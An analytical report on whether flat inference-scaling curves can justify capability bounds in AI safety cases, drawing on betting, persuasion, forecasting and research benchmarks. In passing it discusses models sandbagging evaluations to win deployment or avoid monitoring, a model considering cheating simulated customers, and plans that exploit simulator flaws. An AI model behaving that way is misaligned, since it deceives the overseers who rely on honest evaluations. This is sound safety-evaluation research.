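The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to stake. If a winning bet returns a profit of *b* pounds per pound staked and wins with probability *p*, the best fraction of the bankroll to stake is

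$$f^* = \frac{bp - (1-p)}{b}$$

For an even-money bet (*b* = 1) with a 55 percent chance of winning, the rule sets the stake at 10 percent of the bettor's current money. If the true chance is only 50 percent, a bettor who stakes 10 percent each time and has 60 wins and 60 losses ends with 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent, of the starting money. A small forecasting error can therefore lose a bettor much of their money over a season, even when the staking rule is correct.

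| Bettor | Runs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Person with two years' experience of football models | 1 | +5.1% |
| AI researcher new to betting | 1 | −4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | −7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | −11.2% |
| Standard statistical model from the 1990s | 1 | −15.4% |
| GLM-5 | 5 | −51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | −66.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 | −89.6% |

Models often described a sound plan and then failed to follow it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for the Kelly criterion, never managed to call it, and ended one season by accidentally staking 98 percent of its remaining money on one match. The human profit alone is weak evidence because it came from 39 bets, and the bettor's own probabilities implied a 38 percent chance of a loss. The difference in methods was clearer, as the experienced person's strategy scored 73.1 percent on a 52-point rubric written with experts from betting funds,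 while the best model's scored 26.5 percent.

Grady and colleagues ran every model at its maximum reasoning budget, so the table doesn't show how results change as the budget grows. A flat curve would show that spending more compute gained little. Without a curve, the gain from more compute could be any size, so the results don't support premise 1 of the inability argument.

The same applies to the startup simulation by He and colleagues. Twelve models each ran a company for a simulated year in three separate runs. They had to choose contracts, assign staff, and work out from repeated failures which clients were setting them impossible tasks. Only five models made a profit on average. Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million, and GLM-5 finished with $1.21 million at an eleventh of the inference cost. These are two different models at different prices, so the small gap between their results doesn't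 show whether either would gain little from more inference compute.

Measuring the missing curve for KellyBench would be expensive, because one season costs about $2,000 for a model like GPT-5.4 and results vary widely between runs. Results for Opus 4.6 ranged from a 44.7 percent loss to a 21.5 percent gain, which suggests a standard deviation of nearly 30 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two effort settings, an evaluator would need roughly 130 seasons at each, or about $250,000 per setting. With only five runs per setting, a real improvement could easily look like a plateau. A less noisy measure, such as how much worse the model's probabilities are than the bookmakers', would reduce the cost.

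Neither a set of more than 30 research papers nor a different scaffold helped Opus 4.6. Giving it the experts' rubric raised its score on that rubric to 55 percent and reduced its average loss to 0.7 percent. Three runs are too few to establish an improvement in returns when results vary this much. Still, the rubric result suggests that the model could use better methods than it chose unaided, which is a problem for premise 3, that the tested methods match those others will use.

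Repeated attempts are even less useful to a real bettor than one would think from the scores. GPT-5.4's best run made 34.1 percent, but nobody could have picked that run before the season. The bettor needs a verifier that can pick a good run in advance, and the obvious one is a backtest, which applies a strategy to past seasons.

### Plans that exploit the simulator

Most of the models found strategies that made money in backtests but lost money in the new season. Football had changed, with newly promoted teams that the data hardly covered, but searching through many strategies also turns up some that did well on past data only by chance.

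The selection formula for open-ended writing also applies here, with *r* now the correlation between a plan's simulated and real results. With 100 plans and *r* = 0.5, the winner's simulated result is 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its real result is only about 1.25 above. More planning still improves the real result, but it also widens the gap between the simulated and real results.

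If *r* is zero, only the disappointment remains. Suppose twenty betting strategies are all worthless, and their backtested returns vary around zero with a standard deviation of 15 percent. The best of them will, on average, show a backtested profit of about 28 percent. The experienced human bettor tested about 260 features of the data, and guarded against this by correcting for the number of tests and keeping fewer than ten features.

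A planner that searches for a long time can do worse than the formula predicts, because it may find plans that succeed only through a mistake in the simulator. For example, if a simulated supplier always believed bluffs, bluffing would look like an excellent strategy.

Agents are also starting to build their own simulators. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a simulated startup for 500 days, and the strongest wrote code to forecast customer losses and cash under different scenarios. Agents can use extra computation for such forecasts even when nobody has supplied a verifier. Current models still struggled with the task as a whole. In *AutoVend* (2026), four of five agents managing a network of vending machines did worse than a rule-based method for controlling stock.

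### From simulated shops to real ones

There is little evidence that skill in a simulated business carries over to a real one. Anthropic describes its experiment with a real office shop as the logical next step after Vending-Bench. In another experiment, described by Futurism, two agents given $1,000 to run a kiosk in a newspaper's offices ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Just over half a year later, the newer Opus 4.6 was beating its rivals in the simulation. Because the models differed, comparing these results doesn't show how much harder the real business was. A proper test of transfer would put the same model in both settings.

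Models may also behave differently when they recognise a simulation. Fable 5 considered not making a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. A strategy that depends on cheating simulated customers could fail with real ones, who complain or go elsewhere. But a model might also be more careful with real money, so simulated profits could be higher or lower than real ones, and a developer can't treat them as an upper limit.

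Data from real businesses will likely make simulators better. In a conference talk on Vending-Bench, Petersson (2026), a co-founder of Andon Labs, described how the operating histories of AI-run cafes and shops can become repeatable evaluations. Those records would show what real suppliers and customers did, which a designer otherwise has to invent. But they cover only the choices the shop made, so the designer would still have to guess how a supplier would have answered a different offer.

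## What the cases share and whether the argument goes through

The table compares the six domains. Its last column refers to the five premises by number: small measured returns (1), representative tasks (2), competitive methods (3), no new verifier, tool or training (4), and a margin below the danger level (5).

| Domain | What makes checking hard | Shape of the curve | What moved performance | How long that took | Premises |
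|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Readers disagree about the grade | Flat from 16,000 to 10 million tokens | Retrieval and further training | No time: a retrieval assistant had already scored higher | 1 held, 3 failed |
| Open-ended writing | No test finds the best draft | Almost flat with general reward models | Selectors trained for the task | No time: the same study found both results | 4 failed |
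| Forecasting | The outcome comes late | Nearly flat after about five averaged forecasts | Search, a supervisor agent, newer models | About a year | 1 held, 3 and 4 failed |
| Persuasion | Someone has to survey people | Unmeasured for reasoning effort | Post-training, conversation, instructions to use facts | About seven months | 1 unproven, 3 failed |
| Research judgment | Experiments take months | Rising, by less with each doubling | A newer model, more specific prompts | About six months | 1 doubtful, 3 failed, 5 untestable |
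| Strategy | Nobody can replay the situation | Flat or falling with effort in one simulation | A newer model | About three months | 1 held on one test, 2 unproven |

Where researchers measured something close to a plateau, nobody got past it by running the same procedure for longer. Performance rose because someone gave the system new information, chose better among its answers, trained it further or replaced it. Premise 1 therefore held up fairly well. The argument mostly failed at premises 3 and 4, which a curve of score against tokens does not test.

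A newer model doesn't refute a bound on an older one, so the evidence from strategy, and much of that from research judgment, counts for less here. Search, trained selectors and further training damage the argument more, because people can apply them to a model that the developer has already tested and declared incapable.

Low returns also coexisted with high ability in medical advice and forecasting, where AI systems roughly matched or outperformed skilled people.

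The record probably makes bounds look more fragile than they are, because researchers publish when a new method works, while a plateau that ten teams failed to shift may produce no papers. No developer had formally based a safety case on any of these six curves, so the table shows failures of hypothetical arguments.

### How much a flat curve should change one's mind

Let *B* be the statement that the bound is true, meaning that nobody could push the model past the danger level under the stated conditions. Let *F* be the observation of a flat curve. Bayes' rule gives the probability of *B* after seeing *F*:

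$$P(B \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(F \mid B)\,P(B) + P(F \mid \neg B)\,P(\neg B)}$$

Most of the disagreement about flat curves is about the false-flat rate, *P*(*F* | ¬*B*), which is the chance that a model that could pass the danger level would still look flat in this test.

How strongly a flat curve supports the bound depends on how often a capable but poorly tested model would also look flat. As an illustration, suppose a developer starts with a belief of 0.5 that the bound is true, and a flat curve is 95 percent likely if it is. If a capable but poorly tested model would look flat 60 percent of the time, a flat curve raises the belief to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 0.61. If such a model would look flat only 10 percent of the time, the same curve raises the belief to 0.90. The table adds other false-flat rates and a more sceptical starting point.

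| False-flat rate | Belief, starting from 0.5 | Belief, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A flat curve is therefore strong evidence for a bound only if a capable model would probably have shown a rise. A poor test gives much stronger evidence against a bound than for one. With a false-flat rate of 60 percent, a capable model shows a rise 40 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a model under a true bound. A rise would then lower the belief that the bound holds from 0.5 to 0.11, while a flat curve would raise it only to 0.61.

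The six domains give several reasons to expect a high false-flat rate. The HealthBench models stopped working long before they had used their budgets. General reward models missed most of the good drafts. Five betting seasons per model are too few to reveal a real improvement. A model may also deliberately keep its score low, which would produce a flat line at any budget. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers two motives possible: reluctance to behave dishonestly in a test that asks for dishonesty, and a misaligned wish to win deployment or avoid monitoring. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) therefore applies its inability argument for manipulation only to a model with proper incentives, in scenarios close to real use.

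METR (2026) raised a similar issue in March about Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over how likely the alignment tests were to catch a misaligned model.

Evaluators could measure the false-flat rate instead of guessing it. They would collect past cases in which a later method revealed a strong ability, run the original test on the same models, and count how many look flat. The personalised writing experiments would supply one such case. If two of 20 cases looked flat, the estimate would be 10 percent, but the 95 percent interval would run from about 1 to 32 percent. At 32 percent, the belief would rise only to 0.75. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 cases, none of them flat, and fuzzy domains don't have 300 well-studied cases.

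Repeating a test also helps less than one might hope. Two independent flat curves, each with a false-flat rate of 60 percent, would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.71. But a weak scaffold flattens every curve measured with it, so a second curve from the same set-up may add almost nothing. All six models that looked flat on HealthBench were tested with one scaffold and one judge, so their agreement is less reassuring than it first appears. Barrett and colleagues make a similar criticism of Google DeepMind's scheming case, where the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested.

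### Whether tests can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, however careful the testing. A success proves that the model has at least that much ability, but nobody has a principled way to tell whether a failure reflects the model's best performance.

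Their main example concerns buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker write outside the memory a program has set aside. In one benchmark's initial tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of them. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts. A developer who had treated the first result as an upper bound on the model's ability, even with a generous margin, would have badly underestimated it.

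Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that failing each part of a task shows that a model can't do the whole task. A model can learn from material in its prompt without further training. It might narrowly fail every component of a dangerous task in testing, and then during real use learn what it lacked. This casts doubt on the safety margin in premise 5, since several narrow failures don't add up to a large one.

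Their objection is strongest for systems that act on their own. For misuse, evaluators only need to find what human users could get out of the model, but a misaligned system might use abilities that no human has found. Fine-tuning can expose an ability that a model hides, but only if people have examples to train on, and nobody has examples of a superhuman strategy. I expect the lack of examples to matter even more in fuzzy domains, where reliable ones are scarce at any skill level.

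In Bayesian terms, Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can justify a low false-flat rate. The six domains give this doubt considerable support. But their conclusion goes further than their argument, because a developer who knows the rate only roughly can still learn something from a failed test. The buffer-overflow example shows how badly a weak scaffold can mislead, but not how often this happens. It also comes from cyber, where a model can check whether an exploit worked, so a better scaffold may have helped more than it would in a hard-to-check domain.

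Defenders of inability arguments can answer that a safety case only has to show that the people in the risk model won't reach the danger level, not establish the model's absolute limit. A developer can design the test so that failure is informative. Evaluators can use a version of the model that never refuses, fine-tune it for the dangerous task, and spend more than the expected attacker. They can also set the threshold below the point of real harm, as Goemans and colleagues do by comparing their novice with a trainee. If evaluators with these advantages fail at the easier task, attackers with fewer advantages should also fail at the harder one.

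The two sides disagree less on this point than their slogans suggest. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess the misuse of existing models, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, but they deny that current evaluations meet this condition. They add that meeting it depends on security, because an attacker who steals the weights can also fine-tune the model. States, whose abilities are largely classified, are the hardest attackers to account for.

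Evaluators' advantage over users is harder to maintain in hard-to-check domains. An evaluator may be better equipped than any single user and still be outdone by the most inventive of thousands of users. The start-ups lost in this way when a bot built in under 150 hours won the Metaculus Cup. Some users may also be better equipped than the evaluator. For example, a company can train a verifier for persuasion on surveys of its chatbot's users.

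A threshold set at human level may not be conservative either. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists an open defeater: an AI system may use strategies with no human equivalent, so that a comparison with people understates the risk. The paper proposes no alternative threshold. The speed at which AI produced relevant claims in the persuasion experiments is a mild example of such a strategy. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a system below human level could be dangerous if it automates an attack on an unprecedented scale.

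A third position gives up the claim that the model cannot do something and looks for a probability that it will not, under stated conditions. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, develop the idea for the cyber template. They distinguish the probability of safety that the claim itself states, *P*<sub>c</sub>, from confidence in the argument for the claim, *P*<sub>conf</sub>. Belief that the deployed system is safe depends on both:

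$$P_{\text{dss}} = f(P_c, P_{\text{conf}})$$

They compare this with a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sun all day, and past forecasts of sun may have been right 19 times out of 20. The 95 percent confidence based on that record is separate from the prediction itself.

A developer can therefore choose between a strong claim and a weaker one that is better supported. "The system poses no cyber risk" sets *P*<sub>c</sub> to 1, but few arguments could support it. The developer could instead claim that the probability of harm above a stated number of dollars or lives is no more than a stated percentage. Barrett, Fox and colleagues leave the function *f* open. A pessimist might assume that the system is unsafe whenever the argument fails, which makes *f* the product of *P*<sub>c</sub> and the confidence in the argument. The strong claim with a confidence of 0.6 then gives 1 × 0.6, or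 0.60. A claim that allows a 5 percent chance of serious harm, with a confidence of 0.9, gives 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

The weaker claim also gives less assurance, because it allows any harm below the stated size. Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming case and concluded, citing experience in safety-critical industries, that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment if evaluators don't examine the model's inner workings. A probabilistic bound from a flat curve might be adequate for a harm that a company could compensate for, but not for a catastrophe.

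I find the probabilistic position the most convincing of the three. It incorporates Barnett and Thiergart's point that a model's failure on a test never proves inability, but under it defenders can still count failure as evidence when the test makes failure informative. Its drawback is that developers have to defend a specific probability.

### How doubt adds up

Confidence in an argument falls quickly when several things must all be true for it to hold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyber case with only seven components. To reach 95 percent confidence in the fragment's overall claim, they needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each component.

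They reached this figure in two ways. The product method treats the components as independent and multiplies their probabilities, giving 0.993⁷, or about 0.95. The sum-of-doubts method adds seven doubts of 0.7 percent to get 4.9 percent, which leaves 95.1 percent. The two methods agree closely when the doubts are small.

For the five premises here, either method requires about 99 percent confidence in each to give 95 percent overall. With 90 percent confidence in each, multiplying gives 59 percent and adding up the doubts leaves 50 percent. A careful developer might reach 99 percent for premise 1 by running enough tests, but it is hard to see how anyone could reach it for premise 4, which is a prediction about what other people will build. Barrett, Fox and colleagues likewise expect very high confidence to be hardest to obtain for judgements about future events, and they expect a complete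 safety case to be harder than their fragment.

They caution that the calculation assumes independent claims that must all be true. Real premises are often correlated. For example, a good evaluators' scaffold supports both the measured plateau and the claim that the methods are competitive. When a case needs both claims, the probability that both are true is then higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Five premises at 90 percent each could have an overall probability from 50 to 90 percent, depending on how they are correlated.

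Shared doubts matter more when a developer presents two arguments as backups for each other. If each is sound with probability 0.8 and they are independent, at least one is sound with probability 0.96. If both depend on the same tests, that figure could fall to 0.8. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* records a defeater of this kind, in which two claims rest on the same proxy tests.

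Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that supporting a single claim with diverse arguments might help. A developer with a flat curve would then add another kind of evidence, such as evidence that its safeguards would work even if the model were capable. The inability argument would no longer have to reach 95 percent alone, and it may become unnecessary. The reworked DeepMind case, for example, relies mainly on safeguards, and there are strong reasons to remove its inability branch.

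### What inability arguments carry now

Recent safety arguments rely heavily on inability arguments backed by rather little measurement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its assessment of misalignment in high-stakes settings with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely and that Anthropic would probably mitigate the harm if it occurred. The argument therefore combines inability, alignment and safeguards, and in principle each could make up for weaknesses in the others.

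METR staff reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

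With the other two supports weakened, the conclusion depended mostly on inability. Yet the reviewers were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. In terms of Bayes' rule, they could not rule out a high false-flat rate. Such evidence can make low risk the best guess, but it can't give a decision-maker high confidence that the risk is low.

The review was also fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The reviewers ran no new tests, so their agreement is an expert reading of Anthropic's evidence and adds no separate measurement of what the models can do.

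The inability argument is already weakening for automated research. In its November review, METR could not rule out that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further after reading the related study of research at Anthropic. She said the company seems already to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Catastrophic risk can still be low after a threshold is crossed, because developers set early-warning thresholds below the level at which they expect a catastrophe. But a developer that has crossed one has used up much of its margin.

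Measurement is also getting harder just as the margin shrinks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. If a test has become too easy for the strongest models, a plateau in their scores may reflect the test's limits more than the models' limits.

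### A bound that a developer could defend

Small returns to inference compute do not in general show that a model lacks a capability. A flat curve supports an upper bound on capability to the extent that the test would have exposed a capable model, and only for methods and budgets like those tested, so it cannot support an unconditional claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives as an example of a capability-limited claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". No inference-scaling curve could support that claim, because further training can change the curve.

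The conditions in a narrower claim should match what the people who could cause the harm are able to do. For covert influence by ordinary customers, a developer can reasonably assume that those customers have no access to the weights. For automated AI research, the relevant user is the developer itself, which can fine-tune the model, connect it to internal tools and spend heavily. A claim about automated AI research that excluded training would be easier to support, but it would not cover what the developer can do.

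The compute budget has to match too. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, suggests that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computation with their own models as the public does. That figure is loose, but it amounts to four tenfold increases. A curve that barely counts as flat under McFadyen and colleagues' test, gaining almost 1 point per tenfold increase, would gain almost 4 points over that range if it kept the same slope. The developer should either test at the larger budget or add those points to the margin.

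The expiry date depends on how fast the field moves. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had doubled, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. If the improvements that use up Buhl and colleagues' one-year buffer sped up by the same factor, the buffer would last about six months, or between four and nine months given METR's uncertainty. Progress on fuzzy tasks may be slower, but a developer who bears the burden of proof should assume four months.

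For research judgment, the danger level could be the point at which a model would make a better choice than the developer's own researchers in half of their decisions, because the company would then gain by handing those decisions over. Anthropic's comparison of next steps offers a way to measure this, if evaluators sample decisions at random and have people check the grades. The strongest claim I think a developer could defend would read roughly as follows, with illustrative figures:

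> From 5 December 2026 to 4 April 2027, there is at most a 10 percent probability that anyone at the company could get model M to make better choices than the company's researchers in at least half of their research decisions. This claim covers budgets of up to 100 million tokens per decision, with access to web search, the company's code and experiments of up to one day, and fine-tuning on up to a million labelled comparisons of experiments or papers. It does not cover successors to model M, larger budgets or more extensive training.

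To support the claim, evaluators would have to use the full budget and the permitted training, not just the standard model with a simple prompt. They would also need a measured false-flat rate and a test result well below 50 percent, for example under 30 percent. A result that low could already be hard to get. If a quarter of researchers' decisions were detours, the win rates that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview in April would give about 31 percent overall. No developer has published the tests this claim needs. A developer who ran them would also have to say which new results would make it withdraw the claim before April.

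## What would have to be monitored to keep a bound valid

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, has manufacturers attach safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold counts against the claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In each frame of a simulated drive, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones the software missed, and a share above the threshold counts as a violation.

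UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading indicators, such as uncertain detections, which can give a warning before anything goes wrong. For a capability bound, performance is a lagging indicator, because the bound has already failed by the time someone shows that the system can pass the danger level.

Herd and colleagues convert counts into a degree of belief in a claim. With *k* successes and *v* violations, belief is *k*/(*k* + *v* + 2), and the remaining 2/(*k* + *v* + 2) that is assigned to neither belief nor disbelief stays uncommitted. Their software found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in testing, so belief is 0.956 and less than 0.001 is uncommitted. They then add some uncertainty back because the test images may be unrepresentative. An evaluator who checks a model's persuasiveness every quarter gets only four results a year. If all four are reassuring, belief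 is 0.67 and a third remains uncommitted. Monitoring in hard-to-check domains therefore builds confidence in a bound slowly, and is more useful for detecting that the bound has failed.

### Six indicators

The table lists six things evaluators can monitor to check that premises 3 and 4 of the inability argument (competitive methods, and no new verifier, simulator, tool or training) still hold, with suggested intervals and triggers. The margin is the distance between measured performance and the danger level.

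| Indicator | What to measure | When | By whom | Result that reopens the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom | Gap between the average answer and the best of many, as judged by careful human readers or real outcomes | Quarterly and for each new model | Developer, with outside graders | Average plus headroom reaches the danger level |
| Verifier quality | Correlation between a verifier's scores and true quality, among answers to the same prompt | Monthly and for each notable new verifier | Developer or a government institute | Selection with that verifier would use half the margin |
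| Slope | Gain over the last tenfold increase, up to the largest budget a user could afford | Quarterly, with a larger top budget each time | Developer | Another tenfold increase would use half the margin |
| Outside scaffolds | Best result that anyone has obtained from this model or a similar one | Within two weeks of publication | Independent evaluators | The result uses half the margin |
| Small post-training runs | Gain from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples from the domain | Quarterly and for each new public dataset | Developer, with outside review | The gain uses half the margin |
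| New simulators | Whether the simulator ranks plans or replies as real outcomes do | On release | Independent researchers | Selection with the simulator would use half the margin |

Losing half the margin is a reasonable trigger for rerunning the tests, because the developer needs time to finish them before the other half is gone. Outsiders should do some of the monitoring, even where only the developer has the weights, because a developer with a product to sell has a reason not to look hard for evidence that the bound no longer holds.

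Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring agent benchmark leaderboards, code-sharing sites and preprint servers to find outside scaffolds. This works fairly well for forecasting, which has public tournaments. For persuasion, the equivalent of a tournament is a survey experiment that somebody has to pay for, so a developer might have to offer a prize for the best scaffold.

### Why headroom and verifier quality warn early

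Let *D* be the danger level and *μ* the average quality of a single answer. By the selection formula, choosing the best of *n* answers reaches the danger level once the verifier's correlation with true quality reaches

$$r^* = \frac{D - \mu}{s\, m_n}$$

where the denominator is the headroom. If *r*\* is above 1, even a perfect verifier can't break the bound by selection. If it is below 1, the difference between *r*\* and the best existing verifier's *r* shows how much verifiers still have to improve.

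Evaluators can measure both quantities before anyone builds the more capable system. In the personalised writing experiments by Ma and colleagues, for example, the pool already contained good drafts, so measuring the headroom would have shown, before anyone trained a better judge, that the existing judge was causing the plateau.

Monitoring headroom and verifier quality can warn only of improvements that come from selection. It would not have warned of the forecasting gains from search and a supervisor agent, so a forecasting bound depends more on the indicators for scaffolds and post-training.

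### Numerical triggers for a persuasion bound

Suppose a developer claims that, until 4 April 2027, no customer can get model M to move British adults' opinions by 17 points or more, measured right after a text conversation about politics. The 17-point threshold is illustrative, since nobody has established what level is dangerous. Customers can fine-tune M through the company's service and have it write up to 100 drafts of each reply. When evaluators use the best methods they know, including a selector that chooses among 100 drafts, M moves opinions by 13 points, about the same as frontier models in 2026. The case reopens if that figure reaches 15 points, which would use up half of the 4-point margin.

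The developer must first estimate the headroom. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, choosing among 12 drafts added 0.6 points on commercial models. Nobody has published the selector's *r*, but if it was 0.15, the headroom would be 0.6 / 0.15, or 4 points, with 12 drafts and about 6.2 points with 100. M's average draft would be worth about 12.1 points, because the existing selector accounts for the other 0.9. A perfect selector would take M to about 18 points, past the danger level, so the developer can't ignore verifiers. Selection would take M to 17 points at an *r* of about 0.8 and to 15 points at about 0.47, which is the trigger for verifiers and simulated audiences.

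To check a new selector against that trigger, evaluators need conversations in which participants saw randomly chosen drafts, with the rejected drafts saved. They can then test whether opinions moved further when participants happened to see drafts that the selector rates highly. Individual changes in opinion are so noisy that this would take about 50,000 conversations, or £140,000 at the survey rates used earlier. But evaluators have to collect the data only once per model, and testing each new selector then costs little more than the computation to run it.

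The slope needs a different test from McFadyen and colleagues', which looks at the final doubling of the budget. A slope of 2 points per tenfold increase would use up half the margin if a customer's budget were ten times the evaluators'. That slope adds only 0.6 points over a single doubling, and evaluators would need about 17,300 people per group, at a cost of nearly £100,000, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain. Comparing budgets ten times apart requires only 1,570 people per group and costs almost £9,000, but it could miss a curve that turns upward near the end.

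Scaffolds and fine-tuning could each use a third of the margin without setting off their own triggers. Every month, evaluators should therefore combine all the improvements found so far in one version of M and compare it with the version in the safety case, again with 1,570 people per group.

Because the burden of proof is on the developer, it should reopen the case whenever the test fails to rule out a 2-point gain with 95 percent confidence, that is, when the measured gain exceeds about 0.8 points. This rule would catch a true 2-point gain 95 percent of the time, whereas waiting for a measured gain of 2 points would miss it half the time. When nothing had changed, the rule would still raise a false alarm in about one test in eight. Over four monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be around 40 percent, so the first response to an alarm should be a larger test.

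### How far the same money goes

A developer might state the bound in money, for instance by claiming that nobody could hold a million persuasive conversations for less than $100,000. Such a bound weakens as prices fall, even if no model becomes more persuasive. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, the same sum would buy 13ᵗ times as much after *t* years, or about 47 times as much after 18 months. If persuasion followed the same trend, the million conversations would then cost about $2,100.

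The rate at which costs fall is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold a year on another. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a median 73-fold annual fall in the cost of running a broad index of benchmarks at a given score level.

| Yearly fall in cost | How far the same money goes after 4 months | After 18 months |
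|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 1.5 times | 6 times |
| 13-fold | 2.4 times | 47 times |
| 24.5-fold | 2.9 times | 121 times |
| 73-fold | 4.2 times | 620 times |

Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. A bound on the price of a frontier ability therefore goes out of date fastest just after the developer writes it.

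There is some reason to expect costs to fall more slowly in hard-to-check domains. According to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the five benchmarks behind the 13-fold estimate cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so their answers are all easy to check. Where people have to judge the results, their wages are part of the cost, and wages do not fall 13-fold a year. A cheap automated verifier would remove that part of the cost, which is another reason to monitor verifier quality.

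Stating the bound in tokens avoids the problem of prices, but the largest budget someone can afford still grows. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally risen over time. A test that covered every realistic budget last year may no longer cover them all.

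Training compute can substitute for inference compute. The same study estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to perform equally well. Its worked example, on a graduate-level science exam, implies a lower ratio of about 14. The model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that the larger model reached with 111,300.

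Suppose a bound covers model M up to 100 million tokens per task. At these rates, a successor trained with ten times the compute could do with 100 million tokens what M would need 1.4 to 2.5 billion to do. M might not match the successor with any number of tokens, because more inference can't substitute for more training once M's performance has levelled off. The developer therefore learns little about the successor by monitoring M.

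### Provisions that already exist

Engineers have long treated a safety case as something to maintain. Feakins describes it as a document that lasts from the start of development until decommissioning. Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term "dynamic safety cases" for cases that developers update with evidence from operation, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). For automated vehicles, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says the argument should never be invalid after deployment, so a violated indicator should prompt an update before the risk becomes unreasonable.

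*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* applies the idea to models whose weights, scaffolds and tools keep changing. After each update, the developer shows that it followed a change-control procedure, that the indicators stayed within limits declared in advance, and that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety benchmarks. An inability argument also requires the developer to show that the new version does not perform significantly better than the old one, because an increase in capability could undermine the argument.

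The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues contains two procedures for new kinds of attack: a revision protocol for updating the safety case when circumstances change, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline if the case is failing. Both would work for a capability bound if the developer tied them to numerical triggers.

Developers' own frameworks are weaker. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. The criteria closest to premises 3 and 4 gave these results:

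| Criterion | Highest scores | Companies at 10 percent or below |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why its elicitation is thorough enough | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | At least 5 of 12 |
| States how often it will test | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | 7 of 12 |
| Allows for gains from post-training | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | 7 of 12 |
| Looks for new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere 50% | 9 of 12 |

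Anthropic got full marks for frequency because it specified both a time interval and an increase in compute that would prompt new tests. Naver committed to testing every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. The third row is the closest to a safety buffer. Anthropic considered widely accessible improvements when judging a model's capabilities, and Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to see what fine-tuning and tools had added. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments as of 2025, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

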